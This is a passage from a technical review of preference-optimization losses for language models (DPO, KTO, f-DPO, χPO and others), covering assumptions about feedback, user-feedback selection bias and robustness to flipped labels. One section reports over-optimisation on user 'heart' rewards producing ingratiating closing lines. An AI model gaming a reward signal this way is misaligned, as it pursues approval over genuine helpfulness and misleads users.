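|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
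| 4 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.54 |

The loss multiplies the two terms of the chosen divergence by these weights. With two responses, it reduces to the loss for ordinary desirable and undesirable data. Haldar and colleagues prove that the implicit rewards at the optimum never reverse the true order of the responses. The policy's probabilities follow the same order if beta is small enough that the reference model's probabilities don't reverse it.

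In the experiments, five model configurations answered prompts from UltraFeedback, and a reward model ranked the answers. The researchers kept only lists with clear gaps between neighbouring ranks, which left 1,675 prompts for training and 369 for testing. They trained base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with beta at 0.1 and five random seeds. The baselines were PL-DPO, which extends DPO to rankings, and Mallows-RCPO, which uses another probability model of rankings. On 805 AlpacaEval prompts, GPT-4.1-mini compared each trained model's answers with those of its base model.

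| Win rate against the base model (%) | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-RPO, total variation | 81.2 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 55.3 |
| f-RPO, $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}^-\|\mathcal{D}^+)$ | 70.1 | 69.1 | 88.3 | 51.2 |
| Mallows-RCPO | 58.8 | 61.7 | 83.2 | 50.8 |
| PL-DPO | 56.5 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 48.6 |

Both versions of f-RPO beat both baselines on all four models, though the advantage is small on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The win rates are measured against base models without instruction training, which are easy to beat, and are not corrected for response length.

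A second test measured how well the trained model's average log-probability per token ranked the five stored answers. Spearman's correlation is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relation. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, it rose from 0.031 to 0.165 with $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}^-\|\mathcal{D}^+)$, 0.149 with total variation, and between 0.093 and 0.105 with the other four divergences. $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}^+\|\mathcal{D}^-)$ had the lowest correlation, again far below that of a loss with the same optimum. The standard errors across seeds were at most 0.004, so the gaps are not training noise. Even the best of these small models ranked only 57 percent of pairs correctly.

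On Qwen2.5-7B, total variation raised the correlation from 0.439 to 0.486, the highest of any method, while PL-DPO reached 0.453. But total variation picked the best answer in only 28.4 percent of lists, less often than the untrained model (29.3 percent) or PL-DPO (30.5 percent). A loss whose ideal policy ignores differences among good responses could well have this weakness. The gap to PL-DPO amounts to only about eight test prompts, though, and total variation beat PL-DPO on this measure with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

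The way the researchers built the data affects what the models learned. Before filtering, the smallest generator, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, came last in 80 percent of the lists, so much of the gap between $\mathcal{D}^+$ and $\mathcal{D}^-$ is a gap between its answers and the other generators' answers. A policy can therefore lower its loss by avoiding features of the weak model's style that have little to do with quality.

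### Scalar rewards: f-GRPO

The same losses can also use numerical rewards. In f-GRPO, the policy generates several responses to a prompt. Responses with above-average rewards count as desirable and those below average as undesirable, and rewards further from the average get more weight. On mathematics problems, the Jensen–Shannon version had a better average rank than GRPO in all six combinations of model and training set. The gains were small. For example, after training on one of the sets, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 61.9 percent of the MATH500 problems, compared to 60.6 percent with GRPO.

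The divergence is less meaningful when responses are labeled by whether they are above or below average than when humans label them. No response to a given prompt can be both above and below average, so the two distributions never overlap. The divergence between them is therefore always at its maximum and can't be used to measure how much the policy still has to learn.

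## What each objective assumes about the feedback

f-GRPO counts a response as good if it beats the average response to the same prompt. A user who clicks a thumbs-up applies a personal standard, which may change from one prompt to the next. Pairwise losses tolerate such changes because both responses in a pair face the same standard. Losses on single labels are more exposed to them, but they can use feedback that pairs leave out, such as a user's dislike of every answer on offer.

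### What a comparison has to mean

Because the Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single reward, it assumes more than transitivity, which means that judges who prefer A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. It also assumes that the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. If A beats B 75 percent of the time and B beats C 75 percent of the time, A must beat C 90 percent of the time. If the judges instead prefer A to C only 75 percent of the time, and there are equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting rewards predict 68 percent for the first two comparisons and 82 percent for the third, when the correct figure for all three is 75 percent.

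Cyclic preferences are a more serious problem for DPO. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75 percent of the time, the best fit gives all three the same reward. DPO then leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the reference model, as if there had been no feedback. This can happen when raters focus on accuracy in one comparison and style in another, or when the data combines judgments from raters with opposite tastes.

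The preference model also requires some disagreement, because the size of a reward gap is estimated from how often judges choose the worse response. Many datasets contain no disagreement, such as those in which a program ranks responses by score and the higher score always wins. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a preference probability of 1 implies an infinite reward difference, which the policy can reach only by driving the rejected response's probability to zero. This is true for any positive value of beta.

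f-DPO and χPO keep all these assumptions and change only the link function. Terms that depend only on the prompt cancel as they do in DPO. Suppose that 80 percent of judges prefer the first of two responses that are equally likely under the reference model. All three losses then aim for the same margin, 1.39. With beta at 1, DPO reaches it by giving the better response a probability of 80 percent, f-DPO with forward KL by giving it 76 percent, and χPO by giving it 67 percent. The link changes what the policy does about a preference, but not how the loss interprets the records. χPO's clipping does at least stop the margin from growing without limit when the judges are unanimous.

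The cancellation holds for any loss that depends only on the difference between two scores. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) proves this by adding up the derivatives of the loss with respect to every score for a prompt. In a pairwise loss, each pair contributes equal and opposite terms, so the sum is zero and the loss does not directly push all the scores up or down together. In a loss with separate terms for good and bad responses, the sum is usually not zero. When KTO treats a pair as two separately labelled responses, the sum is zero only if their scores are equally far from the reference point.

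### What a label has to mean

In KTO, the label alone determines whether training raises or lowers a response's probability. KTO therefore assumes that a positive label means the response is good for its prompt, and that all raters apply the same standard.

Suppose the chance of approval is $\sigma(q+b)$, where $q$ is the quality of the answer and $b$ depends only on the prompt. A mediocre answer has $q=-1$ and a good answer has $q=1$. One prompt asks for a simple email and has $b=2$, because users are satisfied with almost anything. Another asks for help with an obscure software fault and has $b=-2$, because even a good answer may not solve the problem.

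| Prompt | Approval of mediocre answer | Approval of good answer | Good answer wins a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Hard | 5% | 27% | 88% |

When raters compare two answers to the same prompt, $b$ cancels, so both prompts give the same result. When they label each answer separately, the mediocre answer to the easy prompt gets far more approval than the good answer to the hard one. If KTO weights both labels equally, its average upward push on a response is proportional to twice the approval rate minus 1. This quantity is 0.46 for the mediocre answer to the easy prompt and −0.46 for the good answer to the hard prompt. Training therefore makes the mediocre answer to the easy prompt more likely and both answers to the hard prompt less likely. The probability lost on the hard prompt goes to responses that nobody rated.

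The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can move the threshold, but only for all prompts at once. When the two labels have equal total weight, KTO promotes a response if its approval rate is above that of the whole dataset. BCO comes closer to a solution. It estimates from the prompt alone how likely a thumbs-up is, and reweights the feedback accordingly. In the example, it multiplies the weight of a thumbs-down by 5.3 on the easy prompt and by 0.19 on the hard one. The push is then positive for the good answer and negative for the mediocre one on both prompts. However, the reweighting treats every difference between prompts as a difference in standards, even where the model's answers to some prompts really are worse.

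Raters differ in strictness too. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), workers rated single responses from 1 to 5. Some tended to give high scores and others low ones, and they rarely changed their score within a session. A model that used the text and the workers' mouse and eye movements explained only about 5 percent of the variation in scores. Comparisons can also be biased. When the researchers asked workers to compare each response with the one from the previous question, they favoured the current response in 70 percent of their answers.

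Differences in strictness matter most when raters see different material. If lenient raters judge the long answers and strict raters judge the short ones, a model learns to favor long answers, even though every rater was honest. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) studies how far someone could steer a model by choosing who rates what, while keeping the number of ratings per person fixed. Assigning raters at random removes the systematic error. In pairwise comparisons, one person normally judges both responses, so a rater's overall strictness cancels out.

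### KTO's theorem on human values

Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels any reward term that depends only on the prompt, so the absolute level of the rewards is lost. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that reward functions that imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy can imply different human values. They define the value of a response as $\sigma(\beta(r(x,y)-z_0))$ and hold the reference point $z_0$ fixed. Adding a term $h(x)$ to every reward for a prompt leaves the preferences and the optimal policy unchanged, as in DPO. But the logistic function is increasing, so the added term raises every value if it is positive and lowers every value if it is negative.

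If two answers have rewards of 1 and −1, with $\beta=1$ and $z_0=0$, their values are 0.73 and 0.27, so people like the first and dislike the second. Adding 3 to both rewards raises the values to 0.98 and 0.88, so people like both. Judges still prefer the first answer 88 percent of the time, so comparing the two answers would not reveal the change, however many comparisons were made.

The theorem is correct, but it gives little reason to expect a better policy from labels, because $h(x)$ depends only on the prompt and does not affect which policy is best. Labels help when they show how two responses compare with responses outside the pair. If both responses are worse than what the model usually writes, DPO still trains the model to raise the probability of one relative to the other, whereas KTO trains it to lower the probability of both if both are labelled thumbs-down. A thumbs-down alone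 does not show whether the response is poor for its prompt or the prompt tends to attract disapproval.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the theorem may explain why KTO's advantage over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. On Mistral-7B, human judges preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's own in 72.9 percent of cases, compared with 62.1 percent for DPO. With GPT-4 as judge, the figures were 65.2 and 60.0 percent. But the human judges also chose between two answers to the same prompt, so their choices did not measure absolute value either.

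### Approval data from deployed systems

Most users never click a feedback button. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions from a Chinese assistant's logs, but far more indirect signs of dissatisfaction, including 10,337 repeated and 4,773 rephrased questions. Behaviour is harder to interpret than a click, though. For example, someone who shares a response may be pleased with it or may want to complain about it.

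Users who click are not typical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, warns that its thumbs data may over-represent both very helpful and very problematic exchanges. Suppose an answer satisfies 80 percent of users, but dissatisfied users are ten times as likely to click. Only 29 percent of its labels will then be positive. Giving positive and negative labels equal total weight corrects for this tenfold difference if it is the same across the dataset, because it lowers the overall approval rate in the same way. No single pair of weights can correct for the difference if it varies by topic.

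Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated feedback of this kind on UltraFeedback, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. The plain average of the labels missed the true approval rate by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model with rough prior knowledge of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond reduced the error to 4 to 13 points. Without that knowledge, the error was still 22 to 33 points, because the labels alone did not contain enough information to separate quality from users' willingness to respond.

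Comparing responses to the same prompts solves one of these problems by keeping prompt effects constant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a Meta AI user would add a heart to a response. Only about 0.1 percent of responses received one, mostly in areas such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Every other response counted as a negative example, so "bad" mostly meant that the user did nothing. Even so, when the model scored ten versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts, its average prediction for each version correlated at 0.95 with that version's real rate of hearts.

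The reward model still sometimes penalised valid refusals, since users rarely react warmly to them, and filtering the training data barely helped. Comparing a refusal with a harmful answer to the same prompt would not remove this bias, because the bias depends on the response and not only on the prompt. Giving the reward model a larger role in training raised the rate of hearts by 28 percent, but training too hard on it produced closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

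Replacing users with an AI judge moves the threshold again. Hong and colleagues asked 26 language models to predict whether users had reacted well or badly, with equal numbers of good and bad cases. All the models leaned towards "good". The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89 percent of the good cases but only 62 percent of the bad ones. Adding a neutral option lowered accuracy because models labelled difficult bad cases as neutral. Uniform leniency would mostly cancel out when two responses are compared, but in unpaired data it causes disliked responses to be labelled desirable.

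### Converting between pairs, ratings and labels

The two ways of producing labels for KTO are to split each pair into a good and a bad example or to apply a threshold to ratings, and they often give different labels. The table compares the two methods for ratings from 1 to 10, with a threshold of 7.

| Ratings of the two responses | As a pair | Labels from splitting the pair | Labels from the threshold |
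|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | First preferred | Good, bad | Good, good |
| 7 and 6 | First preferred | Good, bad | Good, bad |
| 3 and 2 | First preferred | Good, bad | Bad, bad |
| 8 and 8 | Tie, usually discarded | None | Good, good |

Splitting each preference pair into a desirable and an undesirable example makes KTO suppress a response rated 8 if it was paired with a better one, and promote a response rated 3 if it was paired with a worse one. Labeling responses by whether their rating passes a threshold avoids both errors, but it ignores the order of two responses on the same side of the threshold. If the threshold falls between 6 and 7, it also treats the gap between 7 and 6 like the gap between 10 and 1. Threshold labels also depend on how strict each rater is, an effect that comparing responses in pairs had removed.

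Nath and colleagues propose DPL, a loss that uses both the preference between two responses and the rating of each. It combines supervised training on the preferred response, a pairwise term, and a penalty on the rejected response, with weights that depend on GPT-4's ratings. If both responses score at least 7, only the supervised term applies. If both score below 4, only the penalty applies. All three terms apply when one response scores at least 7 and the other below 4. About 17 percent of UltraFeedback pairs have equal ratings, so the special cases are common. DPL beat KTO in tests on Phi-3-Mini, but it changes the loss as well as the labels, so the result does not show how much the ratings alone helped.

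Splitting preference pairs reduced KTO's performance surprisingly little in the KTO paper's tests. In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one response per prompt from the OpenAssistant dataset, which removed 72 percent of the training data. Mistral-7B trained with KTO on the remaining data won 63.1 percent of comparisons with the dataset's answers, against 65.2 percent with KTO on all the responses and 60.0 percent with DPO. The margins of error were near 4 points, so the three results are hard to separate. This was also a mild test of unpaired feedback, because the labels still came from comparisons within a prompt. That kept easy prompts from being systematically more likely to supply good labels, which would happen with thumbs-up/thumbs-down data.

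Splitting pairs into separate examples creates a different problem, because each prompt then has its own threshold between good and bad. A response labelled bad for one prompt may be better than one labelled good for another. Gorbatovski and colleagues simulated this with very small neural networks by adding a constant to the quality of both responses for half the prompts. Networks trained with losses on separate scores had to learn to remove the constant, while those trained with pairwise losses could ignore it. With three hidden units, the networks trained with pairwise losses ranked responses more accurately, but the difference was unclear with one unit and disappeared with more than four.

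Gorbatovski and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. With Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback, four pairwise losses beat four losses that treat each response's score separately by an average of 5.1 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0. With Llama 3.2 3B, the gap was 0.5 points. They did not test KTO itself, but one of the losses, APO-Zero, is equivalent to KTO with equal weights and a reference point of zero. The gap also appeared with f-DPO's forward-KL link, where Qwen2.5-14B averaged 28.4 percent on six mathematics tests with the pairwise loss and 27.5 percent with separate terms. They attribute the gap to limited model capacity. The networks illustrate this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis for models with billions of parameters.

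Pairwise losses based on the Bradley–Terry model can't represent ties, because the model allows only a win or a loss. Developers therefore tend to drop close pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested models of choice that include ties. In one of these, the Rao–Kupper model, the first response wins with probability $\sigma(m-\alpha)$, where $m$ is its margin over the second, so a win is more likely than not only when $m$ exceeds $\alpha$. With $\alpha=\log 3$, two equally good responses tie half the time. The loss on a tied pair pushes $m$ towards zero.

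In translation and summarization, adding tied pairs labelled as wins made plain DPO worse, but versions with an explicit tie outcome did not get worse. Adding ties also kept the policy closer to the reference model. For summarization, the ties were pairs to which a DPO model gave small margins, so that result is weaker evidence about human indifference. A tie also doesn't show whether the two responses are good or bad. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses one category for pairs in which both responses are good, both are bad, or the evidence is too weak. A pairwise loss can treat these cases alike because it should leave the margin small in all three, but KTO would need opposite labels for the first two.

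Converting labels into pairs requires a good and a bad response to the same prompt. Two independently labelled responses form a usable pair half the time if the prompt's approval rate is 50 percent, but less than 10 percent of the time if it is 95 percent, so the pairs under-represent very easy and very hard prompts. Matching a good response to one prompt with a bad response to another gives more pairs, but the terms that depend on the prompt no longer cancel.

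### Assumptions and typical violations

For each loss, the table lists what the feedback must mean to justify the loss and one common way real data violate this assumption.

| Objective | Input | Assumption | Typical violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Differences in a single reward determine how often each response wins | Cycles, forced choices between equals, or a judge that never varies |
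| f-DPO | Pairs | Same as DPO | Same as DPO |
| χPO | Pairs | Same as DPO, with bounded rewards and responses from the reference model | Responses from other models |
| f-PO and EXO with constant labels | Pairs | The recorded winner is better with near certainty | Close pairs on which judges disagree |
| DPO with ties | Pairs and ties | All judges need the same lead before they name a winner | Some judges declare ties more readily |
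| KTO | Single labels | "Good" means the same for every prompt and rater | Approval depends on the difficulty or topic of the prompt |
| BCO with reweighting | Single labels | Good and bad examples differ only in which prompts they contain, apart from response quality | Answers to some prompts are worse throughout |
| KLDO | Single labels | The gap between good and bad examples reflects quality | Good and bad examples come from different models or prompts |

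## What a wrong label does to each loss

Some recorded labels will be wrong even when all raters share one standard. The damage they do depends mainly on the outer loss, the function that turns a margin (in DPO) or a score relative to a reference point (in KTO) into the number that training minimises. In DPO the outer loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin. In KTO with equal weights it is $1-\sigma(u)$ for a desirable response, where $u$ is beta times the difference between the log-ratio and the reference point.

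### Errors, bias and real disagreement

Random flips reverse every label with the same probability, as when raters occasionally click the wrong button. Other errors depend on the example, because judges confuse similar responses more often than very different ones. One-sided flips go mostly in one direction, as when a judge sometimes chooses a better-known model's answer even when it is worse, but never makes the opposite mistake.

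If 60 percent of competent judges prefer answer A, the 40 percent of records that favour B reflect real disagreement and are all correct. A loss has to treat these records like flipped labels, because we can't tell the two apart from the records alone.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects estimates of how often preference labels disagree with a trusted source. They range from 19 to 37 percent for crowd workers on MT-Bench and from 21 to 27 percent for reward models on Reddit summaries. Some of this disagreement must come from real differences in preference rather than wrong labels, so 20 to 40 percent is better read as an upper range for the flip rate.

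They then trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO on labels from an 11-billion-parameter reward model. They treated these labels as correct and corrupted them in three ways: by flipping them at random, by making flips more likely for close pairs, and by adding random errors to the rewards. All three did similar harm at the same flip rate. Below a flip rate of 30 percent, a ten-point increase in the rate lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the starting model at a flip rate of 45 percent, but not at 50 percent. Raising beta did not help and sometimes made the results worse. None of these tests used one-sided flips.

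### How hard one wrong label pulls

Suppose the policy has learned that a response is bad, and a record wrongly calls it good. With beta at 0.1, let the margin of the mislabelled pair be −4.2 in DPO, and let $u$ be −4.2 in KTO. The gradient weights are

$$\text{DPO: }\ \beta\,\sigma(4.2)=0.0985,\qquad \text{KTO: }\ \beta\,\sigma(-4.2)\,\sigma(4.2)=0.0015.$$

DPO therefore pulls towards the wrong label about 68 times as hard as KTO does.

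*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) uses forms of two other pairwise methods that keep DPO's implicit reward and change only the outer loss. Identity preference optimization (IPO) has a squared loss, and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) has a hinge loss. The original SLiC differs a little more from DPO because, as Ethayarajh and colleagues describe it, it compares the policy's own probabilities without a reference model and adds a supervised term.

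The table gives each loss's weight at a beta of 0.1. For KTO, $m$ stands for $u$.

| Method | Outer loss | Weight at −4.2 | Weight at 0 | Weight at 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(m)$ | 0.0985 | 0.05 | 0.0015 |
| IPO | $(m-\frac12)^2$ | 0.94 | 0.1 | −0.74 |
| SLiC | $\max(0,1-m)$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| KTO | $1-\sigma(m)$ | 0.0015 | 0.025 | 0.0015 |

IPO reacts most strongly to a badly misranked pair because the slope of a squared loss grows with the error. Its weight is negative at a margin of 4.2 because IPO lowers any margin above one half.

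In KTO, a wrong label has the same weight as a correct label on the same response, because $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$ is symmetric around zero. In DPO, a wrong label has more weight than a correct one whenever the policy ranks the pair correctly. If the policy ranked every pair correctly by a margin of 4.2 and 20 percent of the labels were flipped, the flipped pairs would make up 94 percent of DPO's total weight. In KTO, with scores of the same size, the flipped labels would make up 20 percent.

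However, training starts far from a score of −4.2. At this beta, that score requires a log-ratio 42 below the reference point, or about 0.21 per token over 200 tokens. When training begins, every log-ratio is zero and KTO gives all examples the same weight, so it does not yet down-weight mislabelled ones.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's contribution to the KTO gradient goes to zero as $u$ goes to plus or minus infinity, provided the gradient of the response's log-probability stays bounded. They regard this as a partial defence against noise, since a desirable response with a very low score may have the wrong label. They also warn that KTO may ignore examples that are hard but correct, and underfit.

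The score measures change from the reference model, so a response becomes "hard" when training on other examples drives its probability down, not just because the model would rarely write it. This could happen to a correct solution in a style that the dataset mostly labels bad, and its gradient would then be as small as that of a mislabelled response with the same score. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower beta and more passes over the data. Halving beta to 0.05 raises the weight in the example from 0.0015 to 0.0049, but it does so for wrong labels as well.

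### What flips do on average

Suppose that one response is truly better, that all judges agree, and that a fraction $e$ of the records name the other response. DPO's average loss on the pair is

$$-(1-e)\log\sigma(m)-e\log\sigma(-m).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(m)=1-e$, so the best margin is

$$m^*=\log\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

Without flips the best margin is infinite. A flip rate of 20 percent lowers it to 1.39.

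For KTO with equal weights, take a response that is truly good and that a fraction $e$ of the records call bad. Its average loss is

$$(1-e)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)+e\,\sigma(u)=(1-2e)\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)+e.$$

If KTO weights good and bad responses equally and a fraction $e$ of labels are flipped, its average loss on any response, good or bad, is the loss without flips multiplied by $1-2e$, plus a constant. With the reference point fixed, as it is in the gradient, flips shrink the average gradient without changing its direction or the best policy. A flip rate of 20 percent shrinks the average gradient to 60 percent of its size, which a higher learning rate could offset.

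KTO's loss is the absolute error of a classifier, and DPO's is the cross-entropy of a classifier of response pairs. Research on classifiers has found that mean absolute error tolerates label noise and cross-entropy does not, as *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) recounts. Robust losses can be slower to converge, however.

| Outer loss | Best margin, no flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
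|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | Infinite | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid (KTO) | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

Every best margin in the table is positive, so random flips below 50 percent do not make any of these losses favor the worse response on average. DPO's best margin of 1.39 is still large. At a beta of 0.1, it means the ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's is about a million times what it was under the reference model.

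The averages assume many records for each pair, but a preference dataset usually has one. A large model can fit a flipped record individually, and DPO, IPO and SLiC all keep a gradient in that direction until it does. If the outer loss has an upper limit, the gradient shrinks toward zero when the model strongly favors the other response, so there is little pressure to fit such records. This probably matters more in practice than where the average optimum lies.

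KTO's tolerance is also a drawback when the disagreement is real. Whether KTO promotes a response still depends only on whether more than half of the raters approve of it, and the score never settles at a moderate value. The optimal score is infinite both for a response that 55 percent of raters like and for one that 95 percent like, although training raises the second one's score faster. DPO's margin reflects the strength of a preference, including any change caused by flipped labels.

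### Unequal weights

The rescaling by $1-2e$ requires $\lambda_D=\lambda_U$. For a truly bad response that a fraction $e$ of the records call good, the average loss is a constant plus

$$\big[(1-e)\lambda_U-e\lambda_D\big]\,\sigma(u).$$

Training lowers the response's probability only while the bracket is positive, which requires a flip rate $e<\lambda_U/(\lambda_U+\lambda_D)$. In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90 percent of the desirable examples and compensated by setting $\lambda_D=13.33$ and $\lambda_U=1$. With those weights the limit is $1/14.33$, about 7 percent. Above that flip rate, KTO on average makes bad responses more likely.

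The damage begins at flip rates well below the limit. When 5 percent of labels are flipped, the push against bad responses is only 28 percent as strong as it would be with no flips, while the push towards good responses is still 95 percent as strong.

The figure of 7 percent is less alarming given the kind of dataset it applies to. Weights of 13.33 and 1 suit data with ten recorded bad labels for every good one. If both kinds of label have a flip rate of 7 percent, about three quarters of the recorded good labels in this dataset must be wrong. The experiment discarded good labels after the labelling, which would have removed nine tenths of the wrong ones too. A reversal would therefore have required an original flip rate above 43 percent.

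Developers can also recompute the weights from the recorded labels. In a dataset with ten truly bad responses for each truly good one, random label flips add false good labels. If examples labeled good and bad get equal total weight, training still pushes truly bad responses down on net at any flip rate below 50 percent. That limit falls to 21 percent if the examples labeled good get 4/3 of the total weight of those labeled bad, and to 16 percent at 3/2, the top of the recommended range. A 1:1 ratio is therefore safer when thumbs-up labels are rare and noisy.

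### A different divergence, the same outer loss

f-DPO, as Wang and colleagues define it, and χPO change the link function but keep DPO's outer loss. A given flip rate therefore leads to the same best margin as in DPO, as long as χPO's clipping permits it, and the weight $\sigma(-m)$ still approaches 1 for a pair that the policy ranks against its label.

The link does affect where a wrong label pushes. Suppose training has made a bad response ten times less likely and a good one twice as likely (density ratios of 0.1 and 2), and a flipped record then labels the bad one as preferred. The table gives the size of each push at a beta of 0.1.

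| Loss | Push raising the bad response | Push lowering the good response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| f-DPO, Jensen–Shannon | 0.050 | 0.018 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 0.721 | 0.036 |
| χPO | 0.068 | 0.186 |

When the label is wrong, forward KL raises the bad response's probability more than twelve times as strongly as DPO does, because its gradient factor is largest at low ratios. χPO lowers the good response's probability about three times as strongly as DPO does. Jensen–Shannon has a weaker effect than DPO on both responses, but its effect is also weaker when the label is correct.

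χPO's clipping gives some real protection. With $R_{\max}=2$, for example, a flipped pair at a margin of −4.2 is outside the permitted range and has no gradient. But this is a change to the outer loss, and one could clip DPO's margin in the same way. To make a loss tolerant of flips, one has to replace the logistic function around the margin. Any of the links could then stay in place.

### KTO's theorem on contradictory preferences

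Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that KTO handles contradictory feedback better than DPO in the worst case. Their theorem concerns a prompt with two possible answers. A majority $p$ of the records prefer answer $a$, and the rest prefer $b$. DPO's optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}.$$

If the reference model favours $b$ strongly enough, the optimal policy still produces $b$ more often than $a$, even though most people prefer $a$. But a KTO update with equal weights always increases the probability of $a$ relative to $b$.

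The bad case for DPO is rare at usual settings. With a 60:40 split and beta at 0.1, the first factor is $1.5^{10}\approx 58$, so the minority answer has to be about 58 times as likely as the majority answer under the reference model. With a 90:10 split, it has to be about 3.5 billion times as likely. The bad case is more plausible at high beta. With beta at 0.5, a 60:40 split requires the minority answer to be only 2.25 times as likely.

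DPO can also be defended here, because its formula is exactly what the KL-penalised objective prescribes. A 60:40 split implies a reward difference of only 0.41, and the penalty keeps the policy from abandoning a strong prior for so small a gain. If $a$ has a probability of 1 percent under the reference model, DPO's optimum raises it to 37 percent. A developer who finds this too cautious can lower beta.

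The theorem compares DPO's final policy with the direction of a KTO step. Starting from the reference model, a DPO step also raises the probability of the majority answer. DPO stops once that answer's relative probability has grown 58-fold, whereas KTO continues until the model always gives the majority answer. Always giving that answer is right if the minority records are errors. If they are sincere, KTO's ideal policy never gives the answer that the other 40 percent of people prefer, and the same would be true for a minority of 49 percent. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

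"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" describes the theorem as evidence about intransitive feedback, but the theorem covers only two answers, and a cycle needs at least three. When KTO splits the pairs of an evenly balanced cycle into individually labeled answers, every answer gets as many good labels as bad ones. If the answers also have the same score, the labels cancel out, and KTO learns as little from the cycle as DPO does.

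Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend DPO for preference data with little noise and intransitivity, and KTO for data with enough of both. They attribute KTO's good results on public datasets to the many contradictions in those datasets. Bounded gradients make this explanation plausible for flipped labels, but the theorem adds little support.

### How fast ranking accuracy falls

Im and Li study how often a model trained on flipped labels ranks new pairs correctly. They analyze DPO, IPO and SLiC together in the early part of training, before the loss has fallen far. They consider both random flips and labels that judges draw with probabilities that depend on the reward difference.

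The theory replaces the language model with a simpler one. Each prompt has an embedding, the vector that the model computes just before choosing a token, and the two possible responses are single tokens. In half of the prompts the first token is correct, and in the other half the second. The embeddings of each half cluster around their own direction on a sphere. A parameter $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $N$ is the number of training examples. For tight and well-separated clusters, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is, with high probability, at most

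$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)\qquad\text{if}\qquad e\le\frac12-O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right).$$

Flipped labels increase the amount of data needed for the guarantee to hold, but the bound on the error does not contain the flip rate $e$. The amount needed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2e)^2$. By that factor, a flip rate of 20 percent requires about 2.8 times as much data as clean labels, 40 percent requires 25 times as much and 45 percent requires 100 times as much.

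The result usefully describes how errors scale, but no realistic dataset meets its exact conditions. The full theorem requires $\cos\varphi < 1/5$ and $\tan\varphi \le \sqrt{\log N}$, where $2\varphi$ is the angle between the two cluster directions. Both can hold only if $\log N > 24$, which means more than 26 billion examples.

Another part of the theorem holds for any amount of data. Reversing every label in a training set makes the model learn the opposite ranking, so the errors at flip rates of $e$ and $1-e$ add to one. The error is therefore one half at a flip rate of 50 percent, and near that point it changes almost linearly with the flip rate.

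A single theorem can cover such different losses because they behave alike early in training. Near a margin of zero, each outer loss is almost a straight line, so correct and flipped labels have equal weight. The average gradient is then the gradient without flips times $1-2e$, for both DPO and KTO. The differences in the table of weights appear only once margins have grown, so the choice of outer loss should matter less in a short run at a low learning rate.

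In their main language-model experiments, Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B for two passes over statements about AI behaviour, with answers of at most six tokens. The distance between the average embeddings of statements that fit a behaviour and statements that didn't was 18.3 for "willingness to make acausal trades" and 5.1 for "desire to remove safety precautions". With all three losses, accuracy began to fall at a lower flip rate on the second behaviour, where it declined roughly linearly towards 50 percent.

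The distance also depended on the model. On the second behaviour it was 3.3 for Llama-3.2-3B and 7.2 for the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, which was also more robust. Im and Li suggest measuring this distance before training and choosing a noise-aware loss if it is small. The tests involve short answers and ranking accuracy, so they don't show whether following this advice improves the quality of long responses.

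### Symmetric losses for pairs

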